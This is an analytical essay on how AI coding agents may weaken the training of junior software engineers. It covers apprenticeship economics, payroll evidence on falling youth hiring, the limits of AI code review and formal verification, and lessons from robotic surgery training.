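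Other professions have the same bargain. In Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, the economist Luis Garicano describes law firms that bill clients $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate's contract reviews. The fees cover her salary while she learns the trade. If an AI agent does the simple work for less, somebody has to decide to pay for her training separately.

### What one junior costs

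Suppose the company with the billing software hires a junior engineer who needs two years of training. The figures are invented. Before agents, her bug fixes and tests were worth $105,000 a year to the company, and she did another $25,000 worth of work that needs a person, such as finding out what the support team wants. Now an agent can do the bug fixes and tests for $15,000 a year, so having her do them saves the company only $15,000. A senior engineer still spends a fifth of their time mentoring her.

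| Per year | Before agents | With agents |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the junior's work | $130,000 | $40,000 |
| Wage and benefits | $90,000 | $90,000 |
| Senior engineer's mentoring time | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Company's loss | $10,000 | $100,000 |

The company used to invest $20,000 in her over two years, and now it has to invest $200,000. Whether it gets the money back depends on whether her training is general or firm-specific, a distinction the economist Gary Becker drew in the 1960s. General training, such as learning how to find a lost update, makes a worker more productive at any employer. Firm-specific training, such as learning why a colleague added an odd-looking tax rule, does so only at the firm that gave it.

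If a company teaches a junior engineer only general skills, a rival will offer her what she is worth as soon as she has them. The company then has to match the offer or lose her, and either way it earns no return on the training. Becker concluded that employers won't pay for general training, so trainees have to pay for it themselves, usually by accepting a low wage. When trainees can't afford to, companies train fewer people than would be best for the industry.

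Most engineers learn some of each. Suppose that after two years she produces $200,000 a year for this company but would produce only $170,000 elsewhere, and that the company pays her $175,000. It keeps $25,000 a year while she stays. If 15% of trained engineers leave each year, she stays 1/0.15 ≈ 6.7 years on average, and the company can expect to keep

25,000 / 0.15 ≈ $167,000

This easily justified investing $20,000 but doesn't justify investing $200,000. To break even, the company would have to keep $30,000 a year, or more with interest.

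If she offered to work for less, she would have to give up her entire $90,000 wage to bring the company's loss back down to $10,000 a year.

If agents also sped up learning, so that she needed only one year of training, the investment would be $100,000 and hiring her would be profitable. The experiments on learning with AI give little evidence of such a speedup, and the clearest harm they found was to people's understanding of the code they were working on. A company can keep some of a trained engineer's value because she knows its own code, so juniors who only direct agents may be a worse investment for this reason too.

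A shortage of senior engineers would not necessarily correct this. It would raise their pay, but if their skills are general, the companies that trained them would get none of the increase. Juniors would have a stronger reason to pay for training but no additional money to do so.

### Why Euler's number comes into it

Garicano and Rayo (2025), in *Training in the Age of AI*, work out when this kind of bargain survives. According to Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026), they assume that the apprentice has no money to pay for training and can't simply promise to pay later. The expert therefore profits from her work instead, and prolongs the training to get more of it.

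A simplified version shows how. Suppose that a fully trained person produces A a year, that output rises in proportion to knowledge, and that the interest rate is r. At time t the apprentice knows enough to produce x(t) a year. If she leaves, she earns x(t) a year from then on. If she stays until her training ends at time T, she works for nothing until then and earns A a year afterwards. She is just willing to stay if

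x(t) = A × e^(−r(T − t))

so the expert lets her knowledge grow at the rate r and no faster. Adding up her output over the whole training and discounting it to the start gives his profit:

profit = A × T × e^(−rT)

This is largest when T = 1/r, which gives x(0) = A/e. The expert first teaches her, for free, enough to produce about 37% of what an expert does. If he taught her less at the start, she would produce too little while he taught her the rest, and if he taught her more, he would have too little knowledge left to sell.

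Suppose AI does all the work below some level for almost nothing. If that level is under A/e, nothing changes, because the apprentice already starts above it. If it is higher, the expert has to teach her up to that level for free before her work is worth anything, and he has less left to sell. Garicano and Rayo define the expertise leverage ratio as the output of a fully trained person divided by that of a novice who knows just enough to beat AI. The critical value is e, or about 2.72. This table applies the simplified version with an interest rate of 10% and holds the expert's output fixed.

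| Expertise leverage ratio | Length of training | Expert's profit compared with before AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2.72 or more | 10 years | 100% |
| 2 | 6.9 years | 94% |
| 1.5 | 4.1 years | 73% |
| 1.1 | 1 year | 24% |

Profit falls slowly at first and then very fast. The simplified version leaves out the expert's teaching time, which would lower profit in the last rows and could turn it into a loss. Garicano and Rayo warn that below the threshold, further advances in AI could cause whole careers to collapse. Rayo told Kellogg Insight that "the currency that apprentices are using to buy knowledge is vanishing".

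The result reverses if AI raises what experts can do faster than it raises what a beginner must know. In the simplified version, doubling A doubles the profit at any given ratio. If AI alone became as good as today's expert but an expert with AI produced twice as much, the ratio would be 2 and the profit would be 188% of what it was before. Training can therefore still be profitable when the ratio is below e, but nobody can guarantee that it will be.

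A company could estimate the ratio for its own engineers by comparing what a senior produces with agents and what agents produce alone. Garicano and Rayo didn't make this comparison. Their apprenticeship model also fits a law partnership better than a software company. A law partner keeps the profit from his associates' work, but a salaried senior engineer doesn't, so she has no reason to ration what she teaches. Engineers take years to train mostly because the work is hard to learn, so a company probably couldn't cut training from ten years to four just because there was less to sell.

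### Careers that pay late

*Immiserizing Automation* (Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia, 2026) shows that automating junior work can reduce the supply of experts even when everyone can borrow freely. Loans may therefore not solve the problem, even if one would let the company in the example hire the junior for almost nothing during two lean years and let her repay the money from a senior's salary.

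In the model, people live for two periods and choose between two careers. One needs no experience and pays the same in both periods. The other requires people to do junior work before they qualify for senior work. Firms can buy machines that do junior work as well as people do, so junior pay cannot rise above the cost of the machines. Cheaper machines raise senior pay, because each senior then has more junior work to build on.

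If senior work accounts for 60% of the value of output, the model's wage formulas give the first three columns of this table. The last column is the junior wage plus half the senior wage, because an interest rate of 3.5% roughly halves the present value of pay received twenty years later.

| Cost of a machine that replaces one junior | Junior pay | Senior pay | Value of the career to someone starting out |
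|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 or more (nobody buys one) | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 1.51 | 0.86 |

Machines that are only just worth buying move pay from the start of the career to the end, and people value money less if they get it later. Fewer of them choose the career, and a generation later there are fewer seniors. Asriyan and colleagues prove that the economy's long-run output falls too. Machines that are much cheaper than juniors reverse the result, as in the last row. (The table keeps the interest rate fixed, while in the model it adjusts.)

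Asriyan and colleagues disagree with Garicano and Rayo about whether there is a market failure that a government could fix to everybody's benefit. If juniors can't borrow, a well-designed loan could in principle leave both sides better off. In Asriyan and colleagues' model, the market already works perfectly, and any policy that prevents the fall in output must make somebody worse off. The main winners are people who are already senior when the machines arrive, which in software would be today's senior engineers, because they get the higher pay without having earned the lower junior wage.

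Older technology provides some evidence for the mechanism. Using US Census data on robots and software, Asriyan and colleagues found that industries where automation mostly affected junior occupations later lost more jobs than industries where it mostly affected senior ones.

### Learning from a weaker mentor

Juniors may also lose out without losing their jobs. Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, assumes that a novice picks up tacit knowledge by working beside an expert and ends up exactly as skilled as that expert. Each expert's project consists of N units of routine work. Machines can do I of them, so the expert hires N − I novices for the rest. The best experts therefore pass on their skill to N − I people each, and the average skill of the profession rises from one generation to the next. Output grows in each period by the factor

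(N − I)^θ

where θ is larger if exceptional experts are more common.

In Ide's illustration, N is 2.7, I is 1 and θ is 0.5, which gives a growth factor of about 1.30. Then machines become able to do another 0.5 units. Output immediately rises by 68%, because the machines are twice as productive as novices and because the novices the best experts no longer need go to work for weaker experts, who can now start their own projects. But the growth factor drops to about 1.10. Three periods later, output is the same as it would have been without the new machines, and in the fourth it is 16% lower. Ide discounts each period by ten years' worth of interest, so on his figures the gain lasts about thirty years.

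Every novice in this example still has a job and as much hands-on practice as before, so the harm comes entirely from having worse mentors. Novices would pay to stay with the best experts, but they can pay only by working for less, and a wage can't go below zero. The junior in the billing example faced the same limit.

Some of the evidence that novices learn this way comes from software. Ide cites a study by Emanuel and colleagues that used office closures and later return-to-office orders at a large American company to measure how sitting near colleagues affected engineers. Younger engineers who sat near more experienced colleagues got more feedback and later wrote better code. Other employers were also more likely to hire them away, as Becker would have predicted.

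Ide shows two ways to reverse the result. Technology may create new tasks that need novices, which gives the best experts a reason to hire more of them. Or machines may save experts so much supervision time that they can take on more projects, each with its own novices. The time saved is too small for this if machines are only slightly better than novices, or if the slowest tasks determine how long a project takes to supervise. The second way could work if agents left a senior engineer free to run four small teams instead of two, but not if they filled her day with pull requests. The latter looks closer to what happened at the company that He and colleagues studied, where the number of reviews per reviewer doubled.

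Engineers also learn from published code and from colleagues elsewhere, so the assumption that a novice learns only from her own mentor is questionable. Call-centre workers kept some of their improvement after their AI assistant broke down, which suggests that AI can pass on good practice too. If agents brought some of the best engineers' knowledge to every company, having a mediocre mentor would matter less.

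### Knowledge that nobody gets paid to share

Becker's problem has a counterpart for a whole profession. An engineer who tracks down a rare fault gets paid for fixing her own system. If she also writes up the cause on a public forum, thousands of strangers benefit and she gets almost nothing. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models this kind of by-product.

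People in the model need general knowledge, such as how databases work, and knowledge of their own situation, such as how this company's billing system uses one. Knowledge of their own situation is useless without general knowledge. When people make an effort to learn, they gain knowledge about their own situation and also add a little to the general knowledge that everyone shares. An agent tells them about their situation directly, so they make less effort and add less to the shared stock. The stock also goes out of date, because the world changes. From one generation to the next it follows

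new stock = 1 / [change + 1 / (old stock + contributions)]

Suppose change is 0.1 and contributions are 5. If the stock of general knowledge is 5, it stays at 5, since contributions raise it to 10 and 1 / (0.1 + 1/10) = 5. If agents permanently halve contributions to 2.5, the stock shrinks but settles at about 3.9. Collapse requires a further step, in which having less general knowledge also makes learning about one's own situation less useful, so people make still less effort, contributions fall again, and so on.

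Whether knowledge collapses completely depends on how strongly people respond to incentives. Acemoglu and colleagues find that if a 1% drop in the reward for learning cuts effort by less than 4%, knowledge erodes but settles above zero. If it cuts effort by more than 4%, there is a tipping point, and a sufficiently accurate agent eliminates the outcome in which knowledge survives. In either case, a moderately accurate agent can make people better off, but a very accurate one makes them worse off in the long run. The policy conclusion of MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026) is a temporary moratorium on agents, followed by a permanent cap on their accuracy.

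Collapse is less likely if people share what they learn more widely, for instance through public forums and open repositories, or if professions require a minimum of training, which limits how far effort can fall. Acemoglu and colleagues give medicine as an example of such a profession. Structural engineering is similar in countries that license engineers, but most software engineers need no licence.

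Critics have mostly questioned the model's assumptions. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) points out that the result depends on how strongly effort responds, which nobody measured, and that the assumption that AI can't create general knowledge is getting harder to defend. Acemoglu and colleagues did try a version in which AI produces its own knowledge. The stock of knowledge then settles above zero even if people stop learning, but it still erodes unless AI can fully replace human effort. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that each generation in the model is made up of identical people and never overlaps with the next. She argues that including older people would change the results about stability. Engineering teams do have overlapping generations, and a few experienced people who keep writing things down may preserve knowledge of a subject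 for a long time.

The milder result probably matters most for training. An engineer who lets an agent solve her problem saves time, and her company is happy with that. But people who would have read her explanation, including juniors at other companies, lose the chance to learn from it.

### Whether companies have stopped hiring juniors

These models describe possible outcomes, and the best data on actual outcomes come from ADP, the largest US payroll processor. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses ADP's records to track employment by age and occupation, and compares occupations by their exposure to generative AI. In the first version, from August 2025, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen 13% relative to other occupations. Employment of software developers of that age fell 20% between October 2022 and July 2025,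 according to a newsletter summary by Yesha Sivan.

The gap has since widened. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, extends the records to June 2026. By then, employment of young workers had fallen by about 11% since November 2022 in the more exposed occupations and grown by about 10% in the less exposed ones. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81), compared with 15% lower a year earlier. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

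Two details fit the training models. The gap came mostly from companies hiring fewer young people, not from more of them leaving. Young workers also lost ground in occupations that rely on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, while employment of experienced workers grew in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge.

Ide reports a similar result from Hosseini and Lichtinger, who compared companies that had adopted generative AI with those that had not. Junior employment fell by 9% at the adopters relative to the others, and senior employment did not change. One technology executive told a New York Times columnist, quoted in Silicon Continent, that his company no longer hired software engineers below mid-level.

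Interest rates are a popular alternative explanation because they rose sharply in 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that the occupations most exposed to AI are on average less sensitive to interest rates. Construction, for example, is highly sensitive to rates but has little exposure to AI. The gap has also kept growing well after rates peaked. But their measure of sensitivity covers workers of all ages, and young people's jobs may depend on rates differently.

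Technology companies also hired too many people in 2021 and corrected for it later. Over-hiring can't explain the whole gap, because the gap remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out technology firms and computer occupations. But software is where the over-hiring happened, so leaving it out can't show what caused the fall there. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say the steep decline for young developers has various causes. When they account for overall changes in hiring at each company, the wider decline becomes significant only in 2024, so AI probably explains little of what happened in 2022 and 2023.

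They list other reasons for caution. The gaps shrink after adjusting for education, some trends began before people used generative AI widely, and the gaps are larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. They call their results descriptive and don't claim to have measured AI's effect.

Ide cites Humlum and Vestergaard, who found that Danish workers had widely adopted chatbots, with little measurable effect on earnings. This conflicts with the payroll data less than it seems to, because those data showed a change in the number of jobs but hardly any in base pay. Johnston and Makridis found gains in both jobs and wages for younger American workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute that result to data that were not detailed enough. In Brazil, de Souza found that AI displaced young people in office jobs but helped them in production jobs.

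Junior hiring in occupations exposed to AI has therefore very likely weakened. AI is probably one reason, but how much it contributed is still uncertain. None of these studies tracked where the young people went instead. Ide mentions press reports of graduates taking jobs at smaller firms that used to struggle to attract them, as his model predicts, but a few anecdotes aren't enough to show how much worse their mentors are.

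### Companies that hire juniors anyway

In employer research by the company Strada, senior talent leaders were 2.7 times as likely to expect AI to increase entry-level hiring in 2026 as to expect a reduction, according to Emerging Europe's *The first rung is vanishing*. Payroll records for the first half of 2026 point to a decrease instead, but some companies have acted on the expectation of more hiring.

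In February 2026 IBM said it would triple its entry-level hiring in the United States that year, including for software developers. Nickle LaMoreaux, its head of human resources, said cutting junior recruitment now would leave the company short of mid-level people later. Hiring them from competitors costs more, and outsiders take longer to settle in. IBM also rewrote the jobs so junior developers spend less time on routine coding and more with customers.

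This reasoning makes sense in the billing example. Hiring trained engineers from elsewhere looks attractive only while somebody else is training them. And if only 5% of a company's trained engineers leave each year, it can expect to keep

25,000 / 0.05 = $500,000

which comfortably covers an investment of $200,000. Large employers with low turnover and a lot of specific knowledge can afford to train juniors even if the juniors' simple work is nearly worthless. A start-up whose engineers move on after two years can't. Moving juniors to work that agents don't do also raises the value of what they produce in the meantime, which shrinks the investment.

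Other ways of paying shift the cost from the company to juniors or the government. Kellogg Insight mentions government grants or loans, and contracts in which trainees agree to work for lower pay for an extended period after training. Singapore's SkillsFuture scheme refunds up to 90% of wage costs to companies that provide certified training in judgment. In the billing example, a 90% refund is worth $81,000 and cuts the company's yearly loss from $100,000 to $19,000. The company still has to provide $50,000 worth of a senior engineer's time, and it could save that money by having the junior approve agents' pull requests all day. The subsidy therefore builds expertise only if somebody checks that the mentoring takes place.

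## Whether AI will also take over the reviewing

Training juniors is worth the money only if companies will still need people who can judge a design when those juniors are senior, and they may not. Engineers have given up plenty of skills without harm, and some of Anthropic's staff expect writing code by hand to be another. If they are right, the argument about expertise could be entirely correct and still hardly matter. People who take this view mostly argue either that agents are like compilers and computer-aided design, or that AI will review what AI builds.

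### Compilers and drawing boards

A compiler translates code in a readable language, such as C, into the instructions that a processor runs. Programmers used to write those instructions themselves. Most programmers today can't, but they build far larger systems than the programmers who did. Mechanical engineers similarly replaced drawing boards with computer-aided design, and hardly anyone thinks aircraft would be better if engineers still drew by hand.

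Programmers don't need to read a compiler's output because the definition of the language fixes what each line means, and someone can check the compiler against that definition once for everyone who uses it. Researchers proved mathematically that one C compiler, CompCert, translates correctly, which *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) counts among the first big successes of software verification. The proof has eight times as many lines as the compiler, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025). Ordinary compilers have no such proof, but they have an enormous number of users. If a fault affects one program in ten million and people compile a million different programs a day, somebody will probably run into it within a few weeks, and one repair fixes it for everybody.

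An agent might be asked to "take each charge out of the customer's prepaid balance". The request doesn't cover what should happen when two charges arrive together, so the agent has to decide. Its decision applies only to one company's code, so if it is wrong, no other company will discover the mistake. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) make a related point about translation in *The proof is in the spec*. Engineers who find a bad rule in a mechanical translator can fix every translation that used it, but when a language model mistranslates something, they can only correct that one output.

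The more important difference is who makes the decisions. A programmer who writes in C decides what the software does, and the compiler preserves those decisions, so programmers gave up very little control when they stopped reading machine code. Engineers who stop reading an agent's code give up more, because the agent makes some of the decisions itself and they may not know which ones.

However, managers have always given programmers vague requests without being able to read the code they got back. They rely on the programmers' record, and an agent with a good enough record could earn the same trust. This is probably a better defence of agents than the comparison with compilers. But managers could trust programmers partly because other programmers reviewed the work and dealt with the failures, and it is unclear whether anyone will still be able to do that.

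A computer-aided drawing program puts lines where the engineer tells it to, so it matters little whether she could draw them by hand. Programs that calculate need more checking. The program that Sleipner A's designers used followed fixed rules, but somebody had to check its results with a short calculation, and nobody did. Engineers were still right to stop doing most calculations by hand, because they needed only a small part of the old skill to check the new tool. The same could turn out to be true of writing code.

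### How much AI reviewers catch

At the company that ordered its engineers to double their output, AI reviewers now examine most pull requests and people review a smaller share than before. This is safer if the AI reviewers detect more of the faults, and it saves more work if they raise fewer false alarms. Suppose 10 of 100 changes contain a serious fault, and an AI reviewer flags 7 of those 10 and 20 of the 90 sound changes. An engineer who checks only the flagged changes reads 27 instead of 100, and about a quarter of the 27 are faulty. The other three faulty changes get through, and to find them she would have to read the remaining 73 changes.

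Developers' impressions suggest that AI reviewers miss a lot. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 54% said that AI comments failed to catch all the important issues at least half the time, and 35% said that the comments were inaccurate at least that often. Yet 78% thought that AI had improved the quality of their reviews, and only 4% thought it had made them worse. A reviewer that misses a lot can still help someone who also reads the change herself. These figures reflect opinions rather than measured detection rates, and they may overstate how much the AI catches, since developers know only about the missed issues that somebody later found.

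*From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (2026) covers 1.02 million reviewed pull requests from 207 projects on GitHub. In projects that adopted AI agents as reviewers, reviews tended to reach a decision sooner when an agent started them or several agents took part. The researchers found no matching improvement in review quality. The link with speed is a correlation, and agents may have mostly started reviews of changes that were easy to decide.

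Companies can add more AI reviewers, and 55% of the developers whom Newman and colleagues asked about AI review had used several passes or several agents on one pull request, or seen others do so. Many found this useful, but some interviewees noticed that the agents would catch the same issues. How much an extra reviewer adds depends on whether it misses different faults. Suppose one AI reviewer finds half of all faults. If five such reviewers missed faults independently of each other, together they would find

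1 − 0.5⁵ ≈ 97%

Now suppose that half of the faults are visible in the code, where each reviewer has a 90% chance of finding them, and the other half depend on facts that the code doesn't show, where each has a 10% chance. One reviewer still finds half of the faults overall, but five find only

½ × (1 − 0.1⁵) + ½ × (1 − 0.9⁵) ≈ 70%

and almost all of the faults they miss depend on the facts they didn't have. The numbers are invented, but the repeated AI reviews of the interest rate function failed in this way.

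Companies can partly fix this by writing down what their engineers know. Of the developers, 32% said AI reviewers got things wrong at least half the time because they lacked unwritten knowledge about the project, and 55% had put their team's expectations into reusable instructions or seen others do so. An AI reviewer with good instructions might have caught the interest rate error. But to write those instructions, someone has to know the convention and realise that the reviewer needs it.

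How well AI finds bugs also depends on how people use it. The lost update is a logic bug, meaning that the software breaks an unwritten rule about how it should behave. Such bugs seldom cause the crashes that automatic tools look for. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compares four ways of finding them with language models and reports that the simplest methods worked best. A more demanding method worked better at Category Labs, which develops software for the Monad blockchain. Backlist's *AI-assisted formal verification of real C++ in the Monad execution client* (2026) reports that leading models often missed bugs in ordinary review there but found them when engineers asked for a proof that the code was correct.

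### Proofs that a computer checks

Proving a program correct starts with a specification, which states exactly, in a formal language, what the program should do. A person or an AI then writes a proof that the program meets the specification, in steps so small that another program, the proof checker, can confirm each one. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, calls writing these proofs one of the best uses for language models, because if a model writes nonsense, the checker rejects it and the model has to try again. He would rather have AI prove its code correct than have people review it.

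Until recently, such proofs took experts years. Verifying the operating system kernel seL4, which has only about 8,700 lines of C, took 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. Claude started from the libraries' fuzz tests, which run a program on many generated inputs to check for crashes. It turned the tests into specifications and proved that no input under 64 MB would make the test programs crash or misuse memory. In some cases it had to repair the code first. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 of these tests.

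A 64 MB file contains about 512 million bits, so there are around

2^512,000,000

possible files of that size, a number with more than 150 million digits. Nobody could test more than a tiny fraction of them, but a proof covers them all. The proofs come to about 180 million lines, as the Russian technology site OpenNET reports in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). No person will ever read them, and nobody has to, because the checker does. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed.

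A library that never crashes can still return wrong answers, and these proofs would not reveal it. For zlib, a widely used method of compressing data, Claude proved something stronger, that the version in the Linux kernel follows the published standard. Most software has no published standard. Suppose someone specifies the prepaid billing feature like this, for a balance B and a charge c:

new balance = B − c if c ≤ B, and B otherwise

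The agent's code satisfies this specification. A checker would accept a proof of it, and the company would still lose money whenever two charges overlapped, because the specification considers only one charge at a time. A better specification covers any number of charges, however they overlap:

final balance = starting balance − sum of all accepted charges

The agent's code can break this rule, so there is no proof that it follows the rule, and an AI trying to write one would get stuck on the overlapping charges. That may be why trying to write proofs led Category Labs' models to bugs they had missed by reading the code.

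AI can write specifications too, but it makes mistakes that a checker can't catch. Tolmach and Klaus, whose company sells verification services, give an example from research by Cornish and colleagues. An AI had to write a formal version of a deliberately false claim, that if 3ˣ = 5 then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the right answer is 9 × 5 = 45). It specified that x was a natural number. No natural number gives 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable. All the specialised models that Cornish and colleagues tested made silent changes of this kind. This suggests that different models can share a weakness, which would make using one to check another less helpful than it seems.

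Tolmach and Klaus also cite an agent that produced valid formal versions of 89.5% of a set of graduate-level mathematical statements, but faithful versions of only 60.5%. In 29 of every 100 cases, then, the computer accepted a statement that meant something else. In a separate study of program specifications, AI judges missed a quarter of the faulty ones. If the same judges checked the mathematical statements, and rejected no good ones, about 7 of the 29 would get through, and the share of wrong statements among those accepted would be

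7 / (60.5 + 7) ≈ 10%

This combines two unrelated studies, so it gives only a rough idea of the size of the problem.

Even so, a person who reviews only the specification has much less to read. Succinct, a company that works on cryptographic proofs, reports in *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* that most of the human work went into the statements and definitions, which people reviewed over dozens of rounds. These can run to a thousand lines for a whole cryptographic protocol, but the engineers found reviewing them much easier than checking every argument by hand. Proofs are also quickly coming to need less human work. In July 2025, Category Labs spent four person-weeks proving that every transaction its software accepts can pay its fees, a property similar to the prepaid balance. In *Finding bugs that frontier models miss*, it estimates that agents could now do more than 95%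 of that proof.

### How quickly AI is improving

These results describe AI at one moment, and it is changing fast. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with 50% success. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that time horizons on mostly software tasks double about every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase in a year. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and it is now as much as 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks.

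The doubling time is more certain than the time horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to do each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But if METR's estimates of human time were systematically off by about as much as people differ from each other, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put the 27-hour horizon anywhere between about 12 and 62 hours.

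Forecasts have also been too cautious. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra guessed that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. In March, by then at METR, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecasts already felt much too conservative.

Success on METR's tasks doesn't translate directly into success at work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style estimates with OpenAI's and Google's data on how AI performs on their own staff's work. The estimated length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or a year and a half at METR's pace. If performance on real work improves at the same pace, the gap only delays the change, but Naam argues that the gap is widening.

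The kind of task matters more for reviewing. METR's main measure uses tasks with checkable answers, and Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where companies can train models by marking their answers automatically. Kinniment and colleagues included some tasks that need judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found no use for the evaluations that AI models designed for them, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models are improving on these tasks too, but no one has a comparably reliable trend for them.

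Reviewing involves checking whether a design meets a stated requirement and judging whether that requirement is the right one. The checking is close to what AI is learning fastest. AI will probably take longer to get good at judging requirements, which is more like designing a useful evaluation.

### What people would still do

If AI reviewers improve but keep missing faults that take unwritten knowledge to spot, people will still review the riskier changes. They will need to know how their systems work and be able to write a small version of a design to check it. The worry about lost expertise is most serious in this case.

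If AI instead becomes reliable at checking designs against specifications, with or without proofs, engineers would mostly state what they want and judge whether the specification captures it. Roychoudhury, Kang and Ray (2026) report in *Skills for the future software profession* that this was the expectation at two meetings of researchers and practitioners in Singapore and New York. They think future engineers needn't be experts in proof but must understand specifications well, along with the field the software serves, such as finance or healthcare. They expect agents to hold the knowledge of software engineering and people the knowledge of their organisation.

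How much building experience it would take to write a specification depends on the part. An accountant who has never programmed could write that the final balance must equal the starting balance minus all accepted charges. She would not need to know that several copies of the program run at once, because the proof has to cover that. But somebody also has to decide what the proof may assume, such as whether the database can fail halfway through a charge. Tolmach and Klaus list similar choices for a queue that several parts of a program share, including whether it can run out of memory. Engineers usually learn about such possibilities from systems that failed, whether or not they wrote those systems. Specifying software therefore seems to take less building practice than reviewing code does, but more experience of failures.

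Even if AI also becomes good at working out what people want, people would still choose between designs, because they have to live with the result. A customer can choose between a cheaper bridge and one that needs less maintenance without knowing how to build either. But she needs an accurate account of what each choice involves, and if no people could check that account, she would have to trust the AI.

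People might also keep the legal responsibility. Roychoudhury and colleagues expect programmers to remain liable for the correctness and security of code that agents write. *Rethinking Software Engineering for Agentic AI Systems* (Alenezi, 2026) reviews 23 studies and finds that writers consistently treat accountability as the part of the work that AI can't take over. That is a prediction about what societies will want, and legislators could decide otherwise. Review practices already differ widely. Newman and colleagues note that Debian, which maintains a version of Linux, requires human review of every pull request, while the company StrongDM instructs its agents that people must not review the code.

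Liability doesn't itself require skill, since an insurer can pay for a collapsed bridge without understanding why it fell. But when an engineer signs off on a bridge, the public relies on her having checked it. If she can no longer check it, people can still sue her if it fails, but her signature gives them no reason to think the bridge is safe.

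## Ways to build expertise when agents do the implementation

A profession can keep certifying people after they stop getting the practice that the certificate is meant to represent. This happened in surgery when hospitals bought robots. Most open operations need four hands, so the senior surgeon has to let a resident (a trainee surgeon) take part. With a surgical robot, one expert at a console can do nearly everything alone. *Learning to Work With Intelligent Machines* (Beane, 2020) describes a senior resident who leads much of a prostate operation by hand. Six months later, in the robotic version, she will be lucky to operate for 15 minutes out of four hours. Her supervisor knows that she needs practice, but also that she is slower than he is and makes more mistakes.

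*Shadow Learning* (Beane, 2018) draws on two years of observation at five sites and interviews at 13 teaching hospitals. In UC Santa Barbara's *Shining a Light on Shadow Learning* (2020), Beane says that surgical residents get "ten to twenty times less practice" with robots and that many finish training without crucial skills. At that rate, residents operate about as much in five years as they used to in three to six months.

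The few surgical trainees who became good at robotic surgery mostly bent the rules. Some specialised in robots early, at the expense of their general training. Others practised on simulators or found chances to operate with little supervision, for example by rotating into departments where surgeons knew less about robots and were more willing to hand over the controls.

Beane observed and interviewed people rather than running an experiment. Engineers also have an advantage over surgeons, because a junior can break a copy of the billing system without hurting anyone. But in both fields, beginners lose practice because an expert with a capable machine no longer needs their help. Beane concludes that organisations should let learners struggle with real work near the limit of their ability. The proposals for engineers differ mainly in how they would restore that struggle.

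### Setting aside time without AI

The simplest proposal is for engineers to do some of their work by hand. It addresses both skill formation and skill decay, and some of Anthropic's staff already do it. Mehra and colleagues note that researchers have also proposed a minimum amount of unaided practice in aviation and medicine.

The cost is slower work. In Bergh and Vassar's experiment, students without AI spent 11.4 minutes on the last of three programs, compared with 5.9 for those with ChatGPT. If agents similarly double an engineer's output and she works by hand one day in five, her output as a share of what it could be is

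(0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 1) / 2 = 0.9

so the company gives up about a tenth of it. That is cheap if the practice works, but a manager with a target will feel the loss every month and the benefit perhaps years later.

The short experiments show that people understand code better when they write it themselves, but not how many hours a week of writing code are enough. The closest long-run evidence comes from *When the Scaffold Stays On*, in which Song Yao followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming site, from 2018 to 2025. Yao linked some of them to two international contests that ban AI and supervise contestants in person. The records don't show who used AI, so Yao looked for likely traces of it, such as more problems solved at the first attempt and fewer quick retries.

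Among users with no link to the contests, those whose traces were one standard deviation stronger gained about 18 fewer rating points after ChatGPT's release, roughly 6% of the average gain. The difference was smaller among users who had reached the contests, and could be due to chance. In one of the two contests, entrants who had started in the AI era and moved furthest towards AI-style practice were on teams that scored somewhat higher without AI (p = 0.055).

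Yao suggests that qualifying rounds without AI let through people who use it to practise better, and stop people who let it do their practice for them. If so, such tests mostly sort people rather than teach them. Solving more problems at the first attempt is also an ambiguous sign, because programmers do that as they improve too.

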